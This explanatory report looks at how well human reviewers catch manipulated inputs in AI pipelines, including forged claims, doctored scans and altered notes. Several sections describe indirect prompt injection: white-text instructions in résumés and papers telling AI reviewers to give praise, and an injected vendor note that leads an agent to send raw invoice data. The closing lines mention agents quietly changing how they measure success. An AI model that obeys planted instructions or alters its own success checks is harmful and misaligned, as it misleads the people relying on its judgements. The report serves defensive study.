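# Human review of automated AI pipelines: how often reviewers catch manipulated inputs, and how much checking is worth doing

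## What is human review in an AI pipeline meant to stop?

An AI pipeline is a chain of automated steps that takes in material, has an AI model process it, and produces a decision or an action. Insurers use such pipelines for claims, and employers use them for job applications. Many of these organisations have a person, called the reviewer, check an input, an output or a proposed action before it takes effect.

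Most of the research literature treats this review as part of "human oversight", which covers many tasks. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that joins computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, includes catching inaccurate outputs, recognising failures, judging fairness and "spotting malicious manipulation". Only in the last of these is somebody working against the reviewer. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which polices how EU institutions handle personal data, regards oversight of a running system as the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect (*TechDispatch #2/2025*).

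### From claim to payment

The German insurer Allianz has run a claims pipeline called Project Nemo in Australia since July 2025. It handles frequent claims of up to A$500 for food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* gives the example of Laura in Adelaide, who loses A$250 worth of food in a 20-hour outage and files a claim online. Seven AI agents (programs that each carry out one task with some independence) then process the claim. A planner starts the workflow, and a cyber agent looks after data security. A coverage agent confirms that her policy pays for spoiled food, a weather agent confirms that there was a matching storm, a fraud agent looks for signs of fraud, and a payout agent works out the sum. An audit agent then summarizes the other agents' decisions for a member of staff, who makes the payment decision. The whole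 process takes less than five minutes.

A person could sit at three points in a chain like this one.

The earliest point for review is intake, before any model has processed the claim. A reviewer doing an **input check** looks at the submitted photo, invoice or form. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a law firm's advice to insurers, suggests asking for the original files, or for several photos from different angles with a reference object for scale. An adjuster can also inspect the damage over live video and tell the claimant where to point the camera. The reviewer sees what is visible when the file is opened, but doesn't yet know what the model will output.

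In an **output check**, the reviewer reads the model's conclusion (covered, not suspicious, A$250) and decides whether to believe it. Some designs also show the reviewer the original claim.

**Action approval** is the last check, just before the money is sent. The reviewer decides only whether A$250 should go to this account now. When an AI agent works on somebody's computer, this check is usually an approval prompt, a message that lets a person allow or refuse one action.

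In Project Nemo, one person checks the output and approves the action at the same time, starting from a summary written by another AI agent. This is efficient and may be enough for a claim over spoiled food. But if the fraud agent has mistaken a forged photo for a real one, an accurate summary of its decision will show no sign of fraud.

Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* describes a process for simple claims in which software reads the uploaded invoice, AI models compare fields such as the date and policy number with the policy data, and cases where the system is uncertain go to a human expert. In German pet insurance, Allianz processed 49.7% of claims in 2025 with no human step. In Australia, where a person makes the payment decision anyway, potential rejections also go to experienced claims handlers. Sending uncertain cases and potential rejections to experts is a sensible protection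 against honest mistakes, and the rule on rejections also protects customers from unfair refusals. Neither rule does much to stop successful manipulation, because a claim that has fooled the model tends to look certain and payable. The EDPS warns more generally that automated systems are often bad at detecting their own limits. Even a system that registers high uncertainty may continue unless its designers built in a way to hand the case over.

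### Forgeries, hidden instructions and planted errors

A manipulated input is material that someone has forged, altered or planted to make the pipeline produce a wrong result. What a reviewer can do about it depends a great deal on the method that person used.

Forged content is the most familiar kind of manipulated input. eWeek's *UK Insurers Face AI-Doctored Claims Aviva Fraud Hits £233M* cites 2025 data from the British insurer Aviva, according to which scammers use AI to fake car accident scenes, alter documents and exaggerate damage. A reviewer could in principle spot a faked picture, because the shadows may fall the wrong way or the dent may not fit the story. Any trace the forger left is visible to the reviewer, but experiments are needed to show whether people notice it.

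A planted error is harder to see because nothing about it looks odd. For example, the car and the garage may be real, but the repair bill shows £1,900 when the garage charged £1,400. To catch this, the reviewer needs something from outside the document, such as the garage's own records. Aviva reports a shift in this direction, from elaborate staged crashes to exaggerated claims for vehicle damage, repair costs, credit hire and injury, and the value of the motor fraud it detected rose by 39%.

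Human review is also meant to stop indirect prompt injection, in which someone places text in a document or web page so that an AI model reading it will follow it as an instruction. Louis Taylor, a British recruiter, found an instruction at the bottom of an engineer's résumé for ChatGPT to describe the applicant as exceptionally well qualified. The applicant had typed it in white, and Taylor saw it only because he had changed the résumé's font to all black, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a reprint from The New York Times. Another candidate hid more than 120 lines of code in the file data of a headshot photo, where a reviewer looking at the picture could not see them.

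Gaube and colleagues name three preconditions for successful monitoring. The relevant cue must be available to the reviewer, who must notice it and interpret it correctly. White text on a white page doesn't meet the first precondition, because an ordinary view of the page offers no cue. A forged photo mostly tests whether the reviewer notices the cue. The figure on the inflated repair bill is in plain view, but it's hard to recognize as wrong.

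### Prompt injection on the open web

Hidden instructions to AI systems already appear on the internet. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections. This covered 1.2 billion addresses. The researchers added matches from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan for machines connected to the internet, for a total of 31,206 candidates. After grouping similar cases and inspecting them by hand, they confirmed 15,387 as real instructions to an AI system. Much of the rest was harmless text such as tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection.

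Only the Common Crawl part gives any indication of how widespread the practice is, because the other two sources supplied only matches. The team confirmed injections on 9,676 Common Crawl pages, or about eight in a million. This is a minimum, because a search for known phrases will miss disguised wording and most languages other than English.

More important for human review, 87% of the confirmed injections were not visible to a human visitor. Most were in places a browser never displays, such as page metadata and the headers a server sends with a page. Others were in tiny or low-contrast type, or behind other elements. The researchers could confirm only 236 as visible on the page.

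Many of the injections were not meant as attacks. For example, 4,093 were written to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 to make bots reveal that they were bots (one injection could count under several purposes). The largest group, 8,894, was meant to disrupt the AI system, mostly by getting it to produce junk such as strings of random numbers. Instructions that would worry a claims department were rare: 48 promoted a job candidate and 13 were designed to extract secrets.

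The injections mostly failed. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections, each in four page formats, and read all 5,200 results. Closed-source commercial models followed the planted instruction in 0.6% of runs. Small open models did so in 8% of runs when they received the page as plain text, which removes the clues that the text was hidden. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but followed it anyway. The experiment tested only summarising, though, and an attacker could do more with an agent that can send email or move money.

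Google also searched Common Crawl and similarly found mostly pranks, experiments and attempts to win better treatment from AI search, with little sophistication. But the number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects both their scale and their sophistication to grow. Most injections are hidden from people, and the risk they pose can't be judged from the average one alone, which is true of every kind of manipulated input.

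### Why an adversary spoils the average

Even ordinary errors are hard for reviewers to catch. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an essay in a psychology magazine, gives the hypothetical example of a medical AI that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and is checked by doctors who diagnose 80% correctly on their own. Those doctors may not reliably recognize which of the AI's answers are wrong.

Nobody chooses ordinary errors, and next month's invoices will look much like last month's. If a model misread 1% of invoices last month and the reviewer caught four in five of the misreadings, it's reasonable to expect about 0.2% of invoices to be misread and get past both again next month. But a fraudster who has found one kind of invoice that both the model and the reviewer wrongly accept can send that kind every time. The failure rate for those invoices is close to 100%, even though it is still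 about 0.2% for honest ones.

Reuse is easy to see in the web data, where 54 templates account for 95% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed. People also adapt their inputs to the results they get. One recent graduate in The Star's article said she had sent out about 60 ordinary applications and got one interview. She then added hidden prompts, which ChatGPT had helped her write, and got six interviews from about 30 applications. This is one person's account with no control group, so the hidden text may not have made the difference. But she changed her input in response to her results, which doesn't happen with accidental problems such as a smudged invoice. The staffing company ManpowerGroup keeps updating its software to catch hidden text and still discovers some of it only afterwards.

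It follows that a reviewer's record on everyday mistakes can't stand in for a record on manipulated items. Somebody has to measure that separately.

### Catch rate, false alarm rate and base rate

Measuring how well review works takes three numbers. The **catch rate** is the share of bad items that a reviewer or an automated check stops. The **false alarm rate** is the share of good items that the reviewer or check stops. The **base rate** is the share of all items that are bad.

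Catch rate and false alarm rate come from signal detection theory, which studies how people tell a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies that theory to people who oversee AI. The two rates are meaningful only together, because a reviewer who stops every claim has a catch rate of 100% but also a false alarm rate of 100%.

When the base rate is very low, false alarms can outnumber the bad items even if a search wrongly flags only a tiny share of the good ones. The phrase search from the web study flagged 20,350 pages in Common Crawl, of which 10,674 were innocent. Out of 1.2 billion addresses, that is a false alarm rate of only about nine in a million, yet more than half of the flagged pages were false alarms.

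It is hard to measure how often inputs are manipulated, because counts can only include what somebody detected. Greenhouse, a hiring platform that processes some 300 million applications a year, estimated that 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick. ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in roughly 10% of the résumés it scans with AI, though its head of data science told The Independent that the share across all résumés is probably a "single digit percentage". Such counts also go out of date. Doctored claim photos increased by 300% in a single year at one large British insurer, according to *How Insurers Are Responding to The Rise of GenAI-Fueled Auto Insurance Fraud*, from NICB, the US insurance industry's crime bureau.

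### What gets through

With those measures, the expected number of manipulated items that get past both the model and the reviewer is a simple product:

N × b × m × (1 − h)

Here N is the number of items, b is the share of items that are manipulated, m is the chance that a manipulated item fools the model, and h is the reviewer's catch rate on manipulated items that fooled the model.

Suppose a pipeline handles 10,000 claims and 0.2% of them, or 20, are manipulated. If the manipulation works on the model in half of those (m = 50%), 10 are left for the reviewer to find. A reviewer who catches 40% of those 10 stops 4 and lets 6 through.

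The remaining 9,980 claims are honest, and a reviewer with a false alarm rate of 5% will stop 499 of them. That is about 125 honest claims delayed for each of the 4 bad claims that the model missed and the reviewer caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much delays and fraud cost, but it explains why Debevoise warns insurers not to overcorrect by slowing down or wrongly denying legitimate claims.

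All these inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If the base rate rises to Greenhouse's 1% and everything else stays the same, 30 items get through. At 10%, 300 do. With the original 0.2% base rate and the 0.6% failure rate that commercial models showed against the web's crude injections, the expected number falls to 0.07, or about one in every 140,000 claims. That last figure is the least trustworthy against a determined attacker, who will keep trying until the model's failure rate, m, is higher.

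The catch rate h covers only manipulated items that have already fooled the model, so a test on all manipulated items can overstate it. Suppose a reviewer catches 9 of the 10 bad claims that the model handled correctly, which may be the clumsy ones, and 4 of the 10 that fooled it. The overall catch rate is 65%, but h is 40%. With 65% in the formula, we would expect 3.5 bad claims to get through instead of 6. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking, could widen that gap, because the model's answer is wrong on the items that fooled it.

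The formula also assumes that the reviewer sees every item. If the pipeline sends a random half of its claims to a person and pays the rest automatically, a reviewer who catches 40% of the manipulated claims they see will catch 20% of all manipulated claims, and 8 of the 10 will get through.

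## How often do people spot a forged document or image?

Organisations seldom know what share of forgeries their reviewers catch, because nobody records the ones they miss. Researchers can measure this by making their own forgeries and counting how many reviewers catch. Several teams did this in 2026 with medical scans, sick notes, photos of damaged goods and bank statements. People who knew they were looking for fakes usually caught between a third and three-quarters of them, but also wrongly flagged many genuine items. Three loan reviewers who had no warning caught about a tenth of the fakes.

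### X-rays from ChatGPT

Radiologists ought to have an advantage, since they examine images for a living. In a study published in *Radiology*, Tordjman and colleagues (2026) tested 17 radiologists from six countries on 264 X-rays, half of them real and half synthetic.

Seventeen radiologists, who did not yet know what the experiment was about, rated the image quality of 154 X-rays from different parts of the body and gave a diagnosis for each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had generated 77 of the X-rays. When the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual, seven radiologists (41%) said the set included AI-generated images.

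That 41% is the share of radiologists who had doubts about any of the X-rays, though many reports present it as the share of fake images that radiologists spotted. Someone who had doubts about five X-rays counts the same as someone who had doubts about 70, so we can't use the figure to estimate how many fakes an unsuspecting radiologist would stop. The other ten of the 17 radiologists went through 77 fakes without remarking on them.

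The radiologists' diagnoses were also about 92% accurate on both real and synthetic X-rays, according to JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*. If someone supports an injury claim with a fake X-ray of a broken hand, a competent radiologist will probably report a broken hand.

The researchers then told the radiologists the purpose of the study and asked them to sort the images into real and synthetic. Average accuracy was 75%, compared with 50% for guessing, and individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%. Average accuracy was 70% on another 110 chest X-rays, half of them generated by RoentGen, a model that Stanford researchers developed to produce such images.

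When half the images are fake, accuracy is the average of the catch rate and the share of real images that people accept, so two people with the same accuracy can have different catch rates. A radiologist with 75% accuracy may catch 75% of the fakes and wrongly reject 25% of the real images, or catch only 60% of the fakes and wrongly reject 10% of the real images.

RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a statement from the journal's publisher, reports no correlation between the radiologists' accuracy and their experience, which ranged from 0 to 40 years. Specialists in bones and muscles did significantly better than the others, which fits the clues the researchers list, such as overly smooth bones, unnaturally straight spines and very clean fractures. Updates to the AI models may remove these clues, as the researchers acknowledged (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026), and the experiment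 took place between April and August 2025.

Four AI models sorted the same ChatGPT images. GPT-4o was right 85% of the time, GPT-5 83%, Llama 4 Maverick 59% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. GPT-4o missed some of the images it had made itself. The two best models came from the company whose model made the fakes, so their scores may not hold for fakes from other sources.

### CT, MRI and ultrasound

For a study in *Clinical Radiology*, Robert Cronshaw and Michelle Williams of the University of Edinburgh showed 182 radiologists 20 AI-generated images and 10 real ones in an online survey. The radiologists caught 75.0% of the AI-generated images and correctly identified 83.4% of the real ones, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images*. Their false alarm rate was therefore 16.6%.

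The radiologists classified 91% of X-rays correctly, 88% of ultrasound images, 77% of MRI scans and 70% of CT scans. AuntMinnie reports that these differences were not statistically significant, and with only 30 images in total, one or two convincing fakes can lower the score for a whole type of scan. The most convincing fake was a head CT that only 24% of the radiologists classified correctly. If a forger can choose which image to send, that 24% matters more than the average.

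Cronshaw and Williams made the fakes with Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older image generator, according to EMJ's *AI Images Challenge Radiology Detection Skills*, so their results probably overstate how well radiologists would spot newer fakes. In their study too, years of experience made no difference, though radiologists whose specialty matched the image did slightly better (80.7% correct against 76.9%). Gastroenterologists in *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images* were 61.2% accurate on colonoscopy images, again with no significant difference by level of training. They easily recognised images from one technique that left visible flaws, but struggled with those from diffusion models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion.

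Results can also be much worse than 75%. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two experienced neuroradiologists labelled 19.3% of synthetic MRI images as synthetic, but also 16.7% of the real ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. In *CT-GAN* (2019), three radiologists who didn't know about the manipulation were fooled by 99.2% of the cancers added to real CT scans and 95.8% of the removals. After a warning, they were still fooled by 70% of the additions and 90% of the removals.

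### Altered doctors' notes

Most people who check documents at work have no comparable training. In *The Mirage of LLM Guardrails*, Yadav and Yadav (2026) asked 123 people in the United States to imagine that they were teaching assistants on a large university course, reviewing doctors' notes that students had sent in to excuse missed exams. Participants could accept each note or flag it as suspicious for the instructor. They knew that someone might have used AI to alter some of the notes.

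Each participant saw three altered notes, three unaltered ones and a nearly blank form that served as an attention check. The 116 people who passed that check made 348 judgements about altered notes and 348 about unaltered ones.

They flagged 125 of the 348 altered notes, a catch rate of 35.9%. Only 45.1% of all the notes they flagged were altered ones, which is enough to work out the false alarm rate:

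- All flags: 125 / 0.451 ≈ 277
- Flags on unaltered notes: 277 − 125 = 152
- False alarm rate: 152 / 348 ≈ 43.7%

Participants flagged unaltered notes more often than altered ones. Altered notes made up 50% of the set, 45% of the flagged notes and 53% of the accepted notes. An instructor who investigated only the flagged notes would have found slightly fewer altered ones than an instructor who picked the same number at random.

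This experiment doesn't show that people are systematically worse than chance at spotting altered notes. The unaltered notes were sample templates from the web rather than real clinical records, and some had placeholder names such as John Doe, which look suspicious. Real notes might have caused fewer false alarms. Yadav and Yadav also used only altered notes in which they had found no accidental changes, so participants faced the better forgeries. Still, participants' flags didn't help identify which notes to investigate. Asking participants to ignore odd cropping and judge only the content barely changed the catch rate (35.6%).

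### Photos and receipts for everyday claims

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, used images closer to those an insurer receives, including photos of dented cars, broken phones, spoiled food and receipts. They told 136 adults without forensic training that some images might be fake, then showed each of them 10 real and 10 AI-generated ones. They prevented participants from zooming in, to match how many claims websites display photos.

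The participants caught 65.4% of the fake images and wrongly rejected 35.8% of the real ones. For spoiled food, which Allianz's claims pipeline handles, they caught 61% of the fakes and wrongly rejected 37% of the real photos.

The catch rate depended heavily on which AI model made the fake. Participants caught 93.0% of fakes from Qwen-Image-Plus but only 48.5% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Tan and colleagues describe the latter rate as indistinguishable from chance, which is a little too pessimistic. Someone who flags images at random will flag the same share of fakes as of real images, so the 48.5% should be compared with the 35.8% of real images that participants wrongly flagged, not with 50%. Participants could therefore still tell Gemini's fakes from real images a little, though much less than they could with fakes from the weaker generators.

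Participants caught 70.9% of the fake receipts, more than in most other categories, but they also called 51.3% of the real ones fake. They seem to have been suspicious of receipts in general. A finance department with the same error rate would send back about half of its employees' genuine receipts.

Answers that took longer were not more accurate. The fastest fifth took about 12 seconds each and were 72.0% accurate, while the slowest fifth took about two minutes each and were 60.6% accurate. People spend longer on images they find difficult, so this doesn't show that answering quickly improves accuracy.

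Four AI models judged the same collection of images. None of them called a real image fake, but each caught only 32% to 58% of the fakes. On average, they caught 5.9% of the fakes made by Gemini-3-Pro-Image.

### Trained clerks and loan documents

Results from lay people in an online survey may not apply to staff who check documents for a living. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, hired three freelancers who had worked as loan processors or underwriters (the people who decide whether a loan is an acceptable risk). Each reviewed the documents of one fictitious applicant, including bank statements, pay stubs and tax forms. All the documents were forged copies of genuine records, with a different name, address and identifying numbers but the same sums of money.

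The reviewers were asked to carry out an ordinary review and note any problems, including doubts about authenticity. Nobody told them that the files contained forgeries. Of their 132 judgements, 115 were "clear". Only 14 (10.6%) included a concern that the researchers could trace to an actual edit.

Reviewers made all of those 14 catches by noticing mismatched account numbers or other identifiers, not by the look of a page. In 23 files the mismatch was within the file itself, and reviewers raised it in 9. Another 78 files had mismatches that could only be found by comparing them with other files, and reviewers raised these in 5. The remaining 31 files had no such mismatch, and reviewers caught none of them. Reviewers also complained about transactions that seemed cropped and backgrounds that didn't match, but the genuine statements look the same.

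Ren and colleagues deliberately left the mismatches in. A more careful forger would remove them, though reviewers might then find something else.

This is a small study. The three reviewers each saw a different set of documents, and all the originals belonged to one person. The pay was $25 or $30 for more than 40 files, which doesn't encourage thoroughness. The authors work for a company that sells tools for detecting forged documents, so they have an interest in the result.

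Comparing the clerks' 10.6% with the 35.9% in the sick-note experiment doesn't show that trained staff do worse than the public. The clerks raised doubts of any kind about only 13% of their files, while the sick-note participants flagged 40% of everything they saw, and people who flag more will catch more by chance alone. The participants had also heard that there might be fakes, whereas the clerks had no particular reason to expect any, which is closer to an ordinary day at work.

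### When one item in a hundred is a forgery

In most of these experiments, at least half of the items were fake. Forgeries are much rarer in real work, so a flagged item is less likely to be forged, even if reviewers perform exactly as well. The table applies the measured rates to 10,000 items, of which 100 (1%) are forged.

| Material | Source | Forgeries caught | Genuine items stopped | Genuine items stopped per forgery caught |
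|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical scans | AuntMinnie | 75 | 1,643 | 22 |
| Claim photos, all kinds | Tan and colleagues | 65 | 3,544 | 54 |
| Receipts only | Tan and colleagues | 71 | 5,079 | 72 |
| Doctors' notes | Yadav and Yadav | 36 | 4,324 | 120 |

Picking items at random would stop 99 genuine ones for each forgery. The radiologists did much better, but a hospital relying on their judgement would still have to question 22 genuine scans for each fake it found.

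Few organisations would tolerate so many false alarms, so their reviewers would have to be less suspicious and would catch fewer forgeries. People also tend to miss more of what they rarely see. For both reasons, people who check routine work by eye probably catch a smaller share of forgeries than participants in experiments that include many fakes and warn people about them.

On the other hand, a real claims handler can do things the participants couldn't, such as phone the garage or look up the customer's earlier claims. They also have more at stake than someone paid a dollar to fill in a survey. These advantages mostly come from information outside the image and have little to do with spotting flaws in it.

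### Checking where a file came from

Several of the researchers suggest relying less on a file's appearance and more on its provenance, a verifiable record of where it came from. The measures RSNA lists for X-rays are invisible watermarks and a cryptographic signature that links each image to the technologist who took it.

To sign an image, the scanner computes a short digital fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. The hospital can later check the signature with a matching public key. If anyone has changed even one pixel, the fingerprint will no longer match. A synthetic X-ray will have no valid signature unless the forger has the key or can make the scanner sign it. The check doesn't depend on how realistic the image looks or on the radiologist noticing anything.

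This suits hospitals because they control the scanners and the archive, and could eventually refuse unsigned images. An insurer has less control over its customers' phones. Tan and colleagues recommend combining trained reviewers and AI screening with C2PA Content Credentials, an industry standard for attaching a signed history to a file. But as long as many honest customers send photos without such a history, an insurer can't treat a missing one as proof of fraud. A valid signature also doesn't prove that the customer's claim is true, since the customer could send an authentic photo of a dent that was there before the policy began.

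For bank statements and pay stubs, Ren and colleagues suggest getting the records from the issuer or through another trusted channel. Comparing account numbers across an applicant's documents takes less work and would have exposed many of the forgeries in their study, but matching numbers don't prove that a document is genuine.

An organisation also has to decide what happens when a provenance check fails. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, used fictitious applicants to test how the federal health insurance marketplace handles this. The marketplace automatically compares applicants' details with trusted sources, such as Social Security and tax records, and asks for documents if something doesn't match.

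The Government Accountability Office (GAO) submitted four fictitious applications for 2024 coverage through the Affordable Care Act marketplace, using Social Security numbers that had never been issued. The applicants failed an identity check but were approved after sending false identity documents, according to Roll Call's *ACA marketplace allowed fake enrollees, possible fraud, GAO says* (2025). In some cases GAO ignored a request for documents and got coverage anyway. GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) reports that 18 of 20 fictitious applicants for 2025 still had coverage that September, and that their subsidies cost the government more than $10,000 a month.

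GAO warns that these results don't generalise to all enrolments, and they test the whole process rather than a reviewer's ability to spot forgeries. Still, the 2024 applications had already had a problem at the identity check, and the marketplace then let the applicants resolve it with documents, which a forger can supply.

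## Can reviewers catch what their screen does not show?

Most reviewers may miss the mismatched account number on a forged bank statement, but a more careful one could find it because it is on the screen. In some pipelines, though, the AI model receives material that the reviewer's screen doesn't show. Reading more carefully doesn't help a reviewer catch manipulation in that material.

A reviewer's screen can fail to show a manipulation in three ways. A file may contain text that the model reads but the page doesn't display. The reviewer may be relying on a summary from a model that has already been misled. Or an approval prompt may show only one harmless step of a sequence that is harmful as a whole.

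### Instructions for AI reviewers in research papers

The best-documented cases of hidden text come from academic peer review, in which journals and conferences ask other researchers to judge a paper before accepting it. Some reviewers give the paper to a chatbot, often against the rules. An author who expects this can add an indirect prompt injection, such as an instruction to praise the paper, and hide it from human readers.

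This works because a PDF file stores the characters of each piece of text along with their position, size and colour. A PDF viewer uses all of this to draw the page, so white type on a white background is invisible. Software that prepares the file for a language model often extracts only the characters, which makes the hidden sentence look like any other. The Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel, quoted by Techdirt, warned that an AI assistant summarising a legal brief could likewise read instructions that the judge never sees.

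A July 2025 audit found hidden instructions in 18 preprints (papers posted online before peer review), according to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 sources. *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers* (Jones, 2026) puts the number at 17, from 14 institutions.

A more recent case got through peer review. In October 2026, *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* published an article containing instructions to write a positive review and avoid anything negative. Zeynep Arsel, a marketing professor at Concordia University, pointed this out on LinkedIn. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted the article in November for breaching its editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden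 prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) reports that the authors confirmed adding the prompt to a revised manuscript in tiny white type.

Arsel blamed reviewers who don't read the papers they are given and publishers who leave the final copyediting to machines. Blaming the reviewers may be unfair here, because a reviewer who read every line on the screen would not have seen the instruction. Copyeditors usually work on the text itself, so they had a better chance of finding it.

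Such text can be much easier to find with a search than by eye. Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University, searched a different preprint for the word "ignore" and found a tiny text box inside a figure, in the same colour as the graph. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that the text box isn't in the version the journal published.

None of these cases shows that the instruction changed a decision, and Wang and colleagues found little evidence on that point. Experiments do show what can happen when a reviewer relies on a chatbot. In *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) asked four commercial models whether to accept or reject 180 medical manuscripts, then hid an instruction in each manuscript to recommend the opposite. The recommendation changed in 608 of 720 cases (84.4%),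 with the rate ranging from 57.2% for Claude Opus 4 to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.

The experiment dates from mid-2025, and newer models may be harder to mislead. In the web study described earlier, commercial models rarely followed the injections, though they were summarising pages rather than judging papers.

### How conferences and publishers responded

Conferences have responded partly by making rules. The machine-learning conference AISTATS treats hidden requests for a favourable review as misconduct and bars its reviewers from using language models, according to Wang and colleagues. COLM requires authors and reviewers to disclose substantive help from AI, and KDD restricts sending manuscript text to outside services. EMNLP passes possible integrity problems to senior people for verification, while ICLR combines automated screening with checks by several people and a right of appeal. South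 Korean guidelines ban hidden prompts, according to a headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026).

One author of a July 2025 preprint defended the hidden text as a test of whether reviewers were following the rules, while another planned to withdraw the paper. Zhicheng Lin's *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* rejects this defence because the instructions consistently served the authors' interests.

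A genuine test for AI use doesn't need to ask for praise. For ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference, organisers placed random markers in manuscripts to reveal AI-written reviews. They checked the results by hand and penalised reviewers who had used AI after agreeing not to. In earlier experiments that Wang and colleagues describe, markers prompting an AI reviewer to include a random citation worked in 98.6% of AI-written reviews on average.

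Organisers who do this exploit the same difference between what humans see and what machines read as the dishonest authors do. According to a headline in another 2026 edition of *Weekend reads*, scientists "decry" a conference's use of hidden prompts to catch AI reviews.

It's unclear whether any of these rules change what authors do. Wang and colleagues found much better evidence that AI policies are spreading than that they work.

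### When the summary is already wrong

A reviewer who doesn't open the original file depends on what the model wrote about it. Wang and colleagues report that each of 22,977 papers at the AAAI-26 conference received a clearly labelled AI review in addition to the human ones. The AI review gave no score or recommendation, but senior committee members could consult it. If a hidden instruction had shaped such a review, they might not have been able to tell from its wording.

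A model misled by hidden text may also leave out faults it would otherwise have reported. Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, planted flaws in a urology paper and had three older, low-cost models review it with and without hidden text. The models found all the planted flaws in 18.9% of reviews without the hidden text and in 8.5% with it. For flaws in the methods section, the share fell from 56.3% to 25.6%. Under a neutral prompt, recommendations to accept the paper rose from 0% to nearly 100%.

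All the versions came from one paper, so the exact figures may not hold for other papers or newer models. But the result suggests that an editor can't simply discount a suspiciously positive review, because the review may also lack the facts that would justify rejecting the paper.

Authors can get a similar effect without hiding anything. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, reworded abstracts without changing the science. The strongest version of the rewording succeeded about 38% of the time, and more than 50% when the original AI review had suggested rejection. It raised ratings from Gemini 3 Flash by 1.31 points on a ten-point scale, and took about five minutes and $1 per paper. The human and the model see the same words, but the rewording is hard to tell from ordinary editing. An editor who reads only the AI review sees a more favorable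 assessment with no sign that rewording produced it.

Wang and colleagues describe another experiment in which researchers repeatedly rewrote whole papers in response to AI feedback without changing the scientific evidence. The rewriting succeeded 75.1% of the time and raised scores by an average of 1.21 points. Criticisms sometimes became milder or disappeared even though the weaknesses were still in the paper.

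### Harmless steps in a harmful sequence

When an AI agent asks for permission, the reviewer may see an accurate description of the next action and still not know enough to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. An instruction injected into a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

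The user has approved this auditor as a recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name is ordinary, but the file contains a problem the agent introduced several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. They call a violation local if it is visible in the request itself, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient.

They propose an approval prompt, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that shows the consequence of an action as well as the action. A recorder that the agent can't alter logs what the agent does and which files it uses. When the agent builds a file from several others, the system assumes that the new file may contain material from all of them. Before an important action, it works out what the action would do given that history. The reviewer then sees:

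- the user's original restriction, word for word;
- the exact tool, file and recipient, taken from the recorder rather than from the agent's description;
- a statement of the combined effect, in this case that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor;
- links to the logged events behind that statement, with any missing evidence marked as missing.

The prompt doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the effect with the restriction.

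Hossain and colleagues tested the idea on 80 unpaid volunteers, divided among four versions of the prompt. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them malicious. The table shows the results converted into catch rates and false alarm rates.

| What the prompt showed | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
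| Exact details, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised by consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts in any form. The ledger's advantage over an ordinary log is less certain. After statistical adjustment, ledger users' approval rate for malicious requests was 7.9 percentage points lower, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The ledger also didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, where each group approved 7 of 30.

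The volunteers always saw correct statements, but in real use software has to find the consequences first. In a separate test, it detected 86.2% of cumulative violations. Ledger users caught 58 of 80 such violations (72.5%) and log users caught 51 (63.8%). If ledger users caught none of the violations that the software missed, their catch rate would drop to about 63%, no better than the log users' rate. This assumption is pessimistic because ledger users could still inspect the logged events, but an incomplete summary could also make them less likely to look.

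### Choices that the user never saw

The sequences in that study had at most 12 steps. An agent that writes software for hours may take far more, and it can make important choices without asking for approval. A reviewer could read the final result carefully and never learn that the agent had changed how it measured success.

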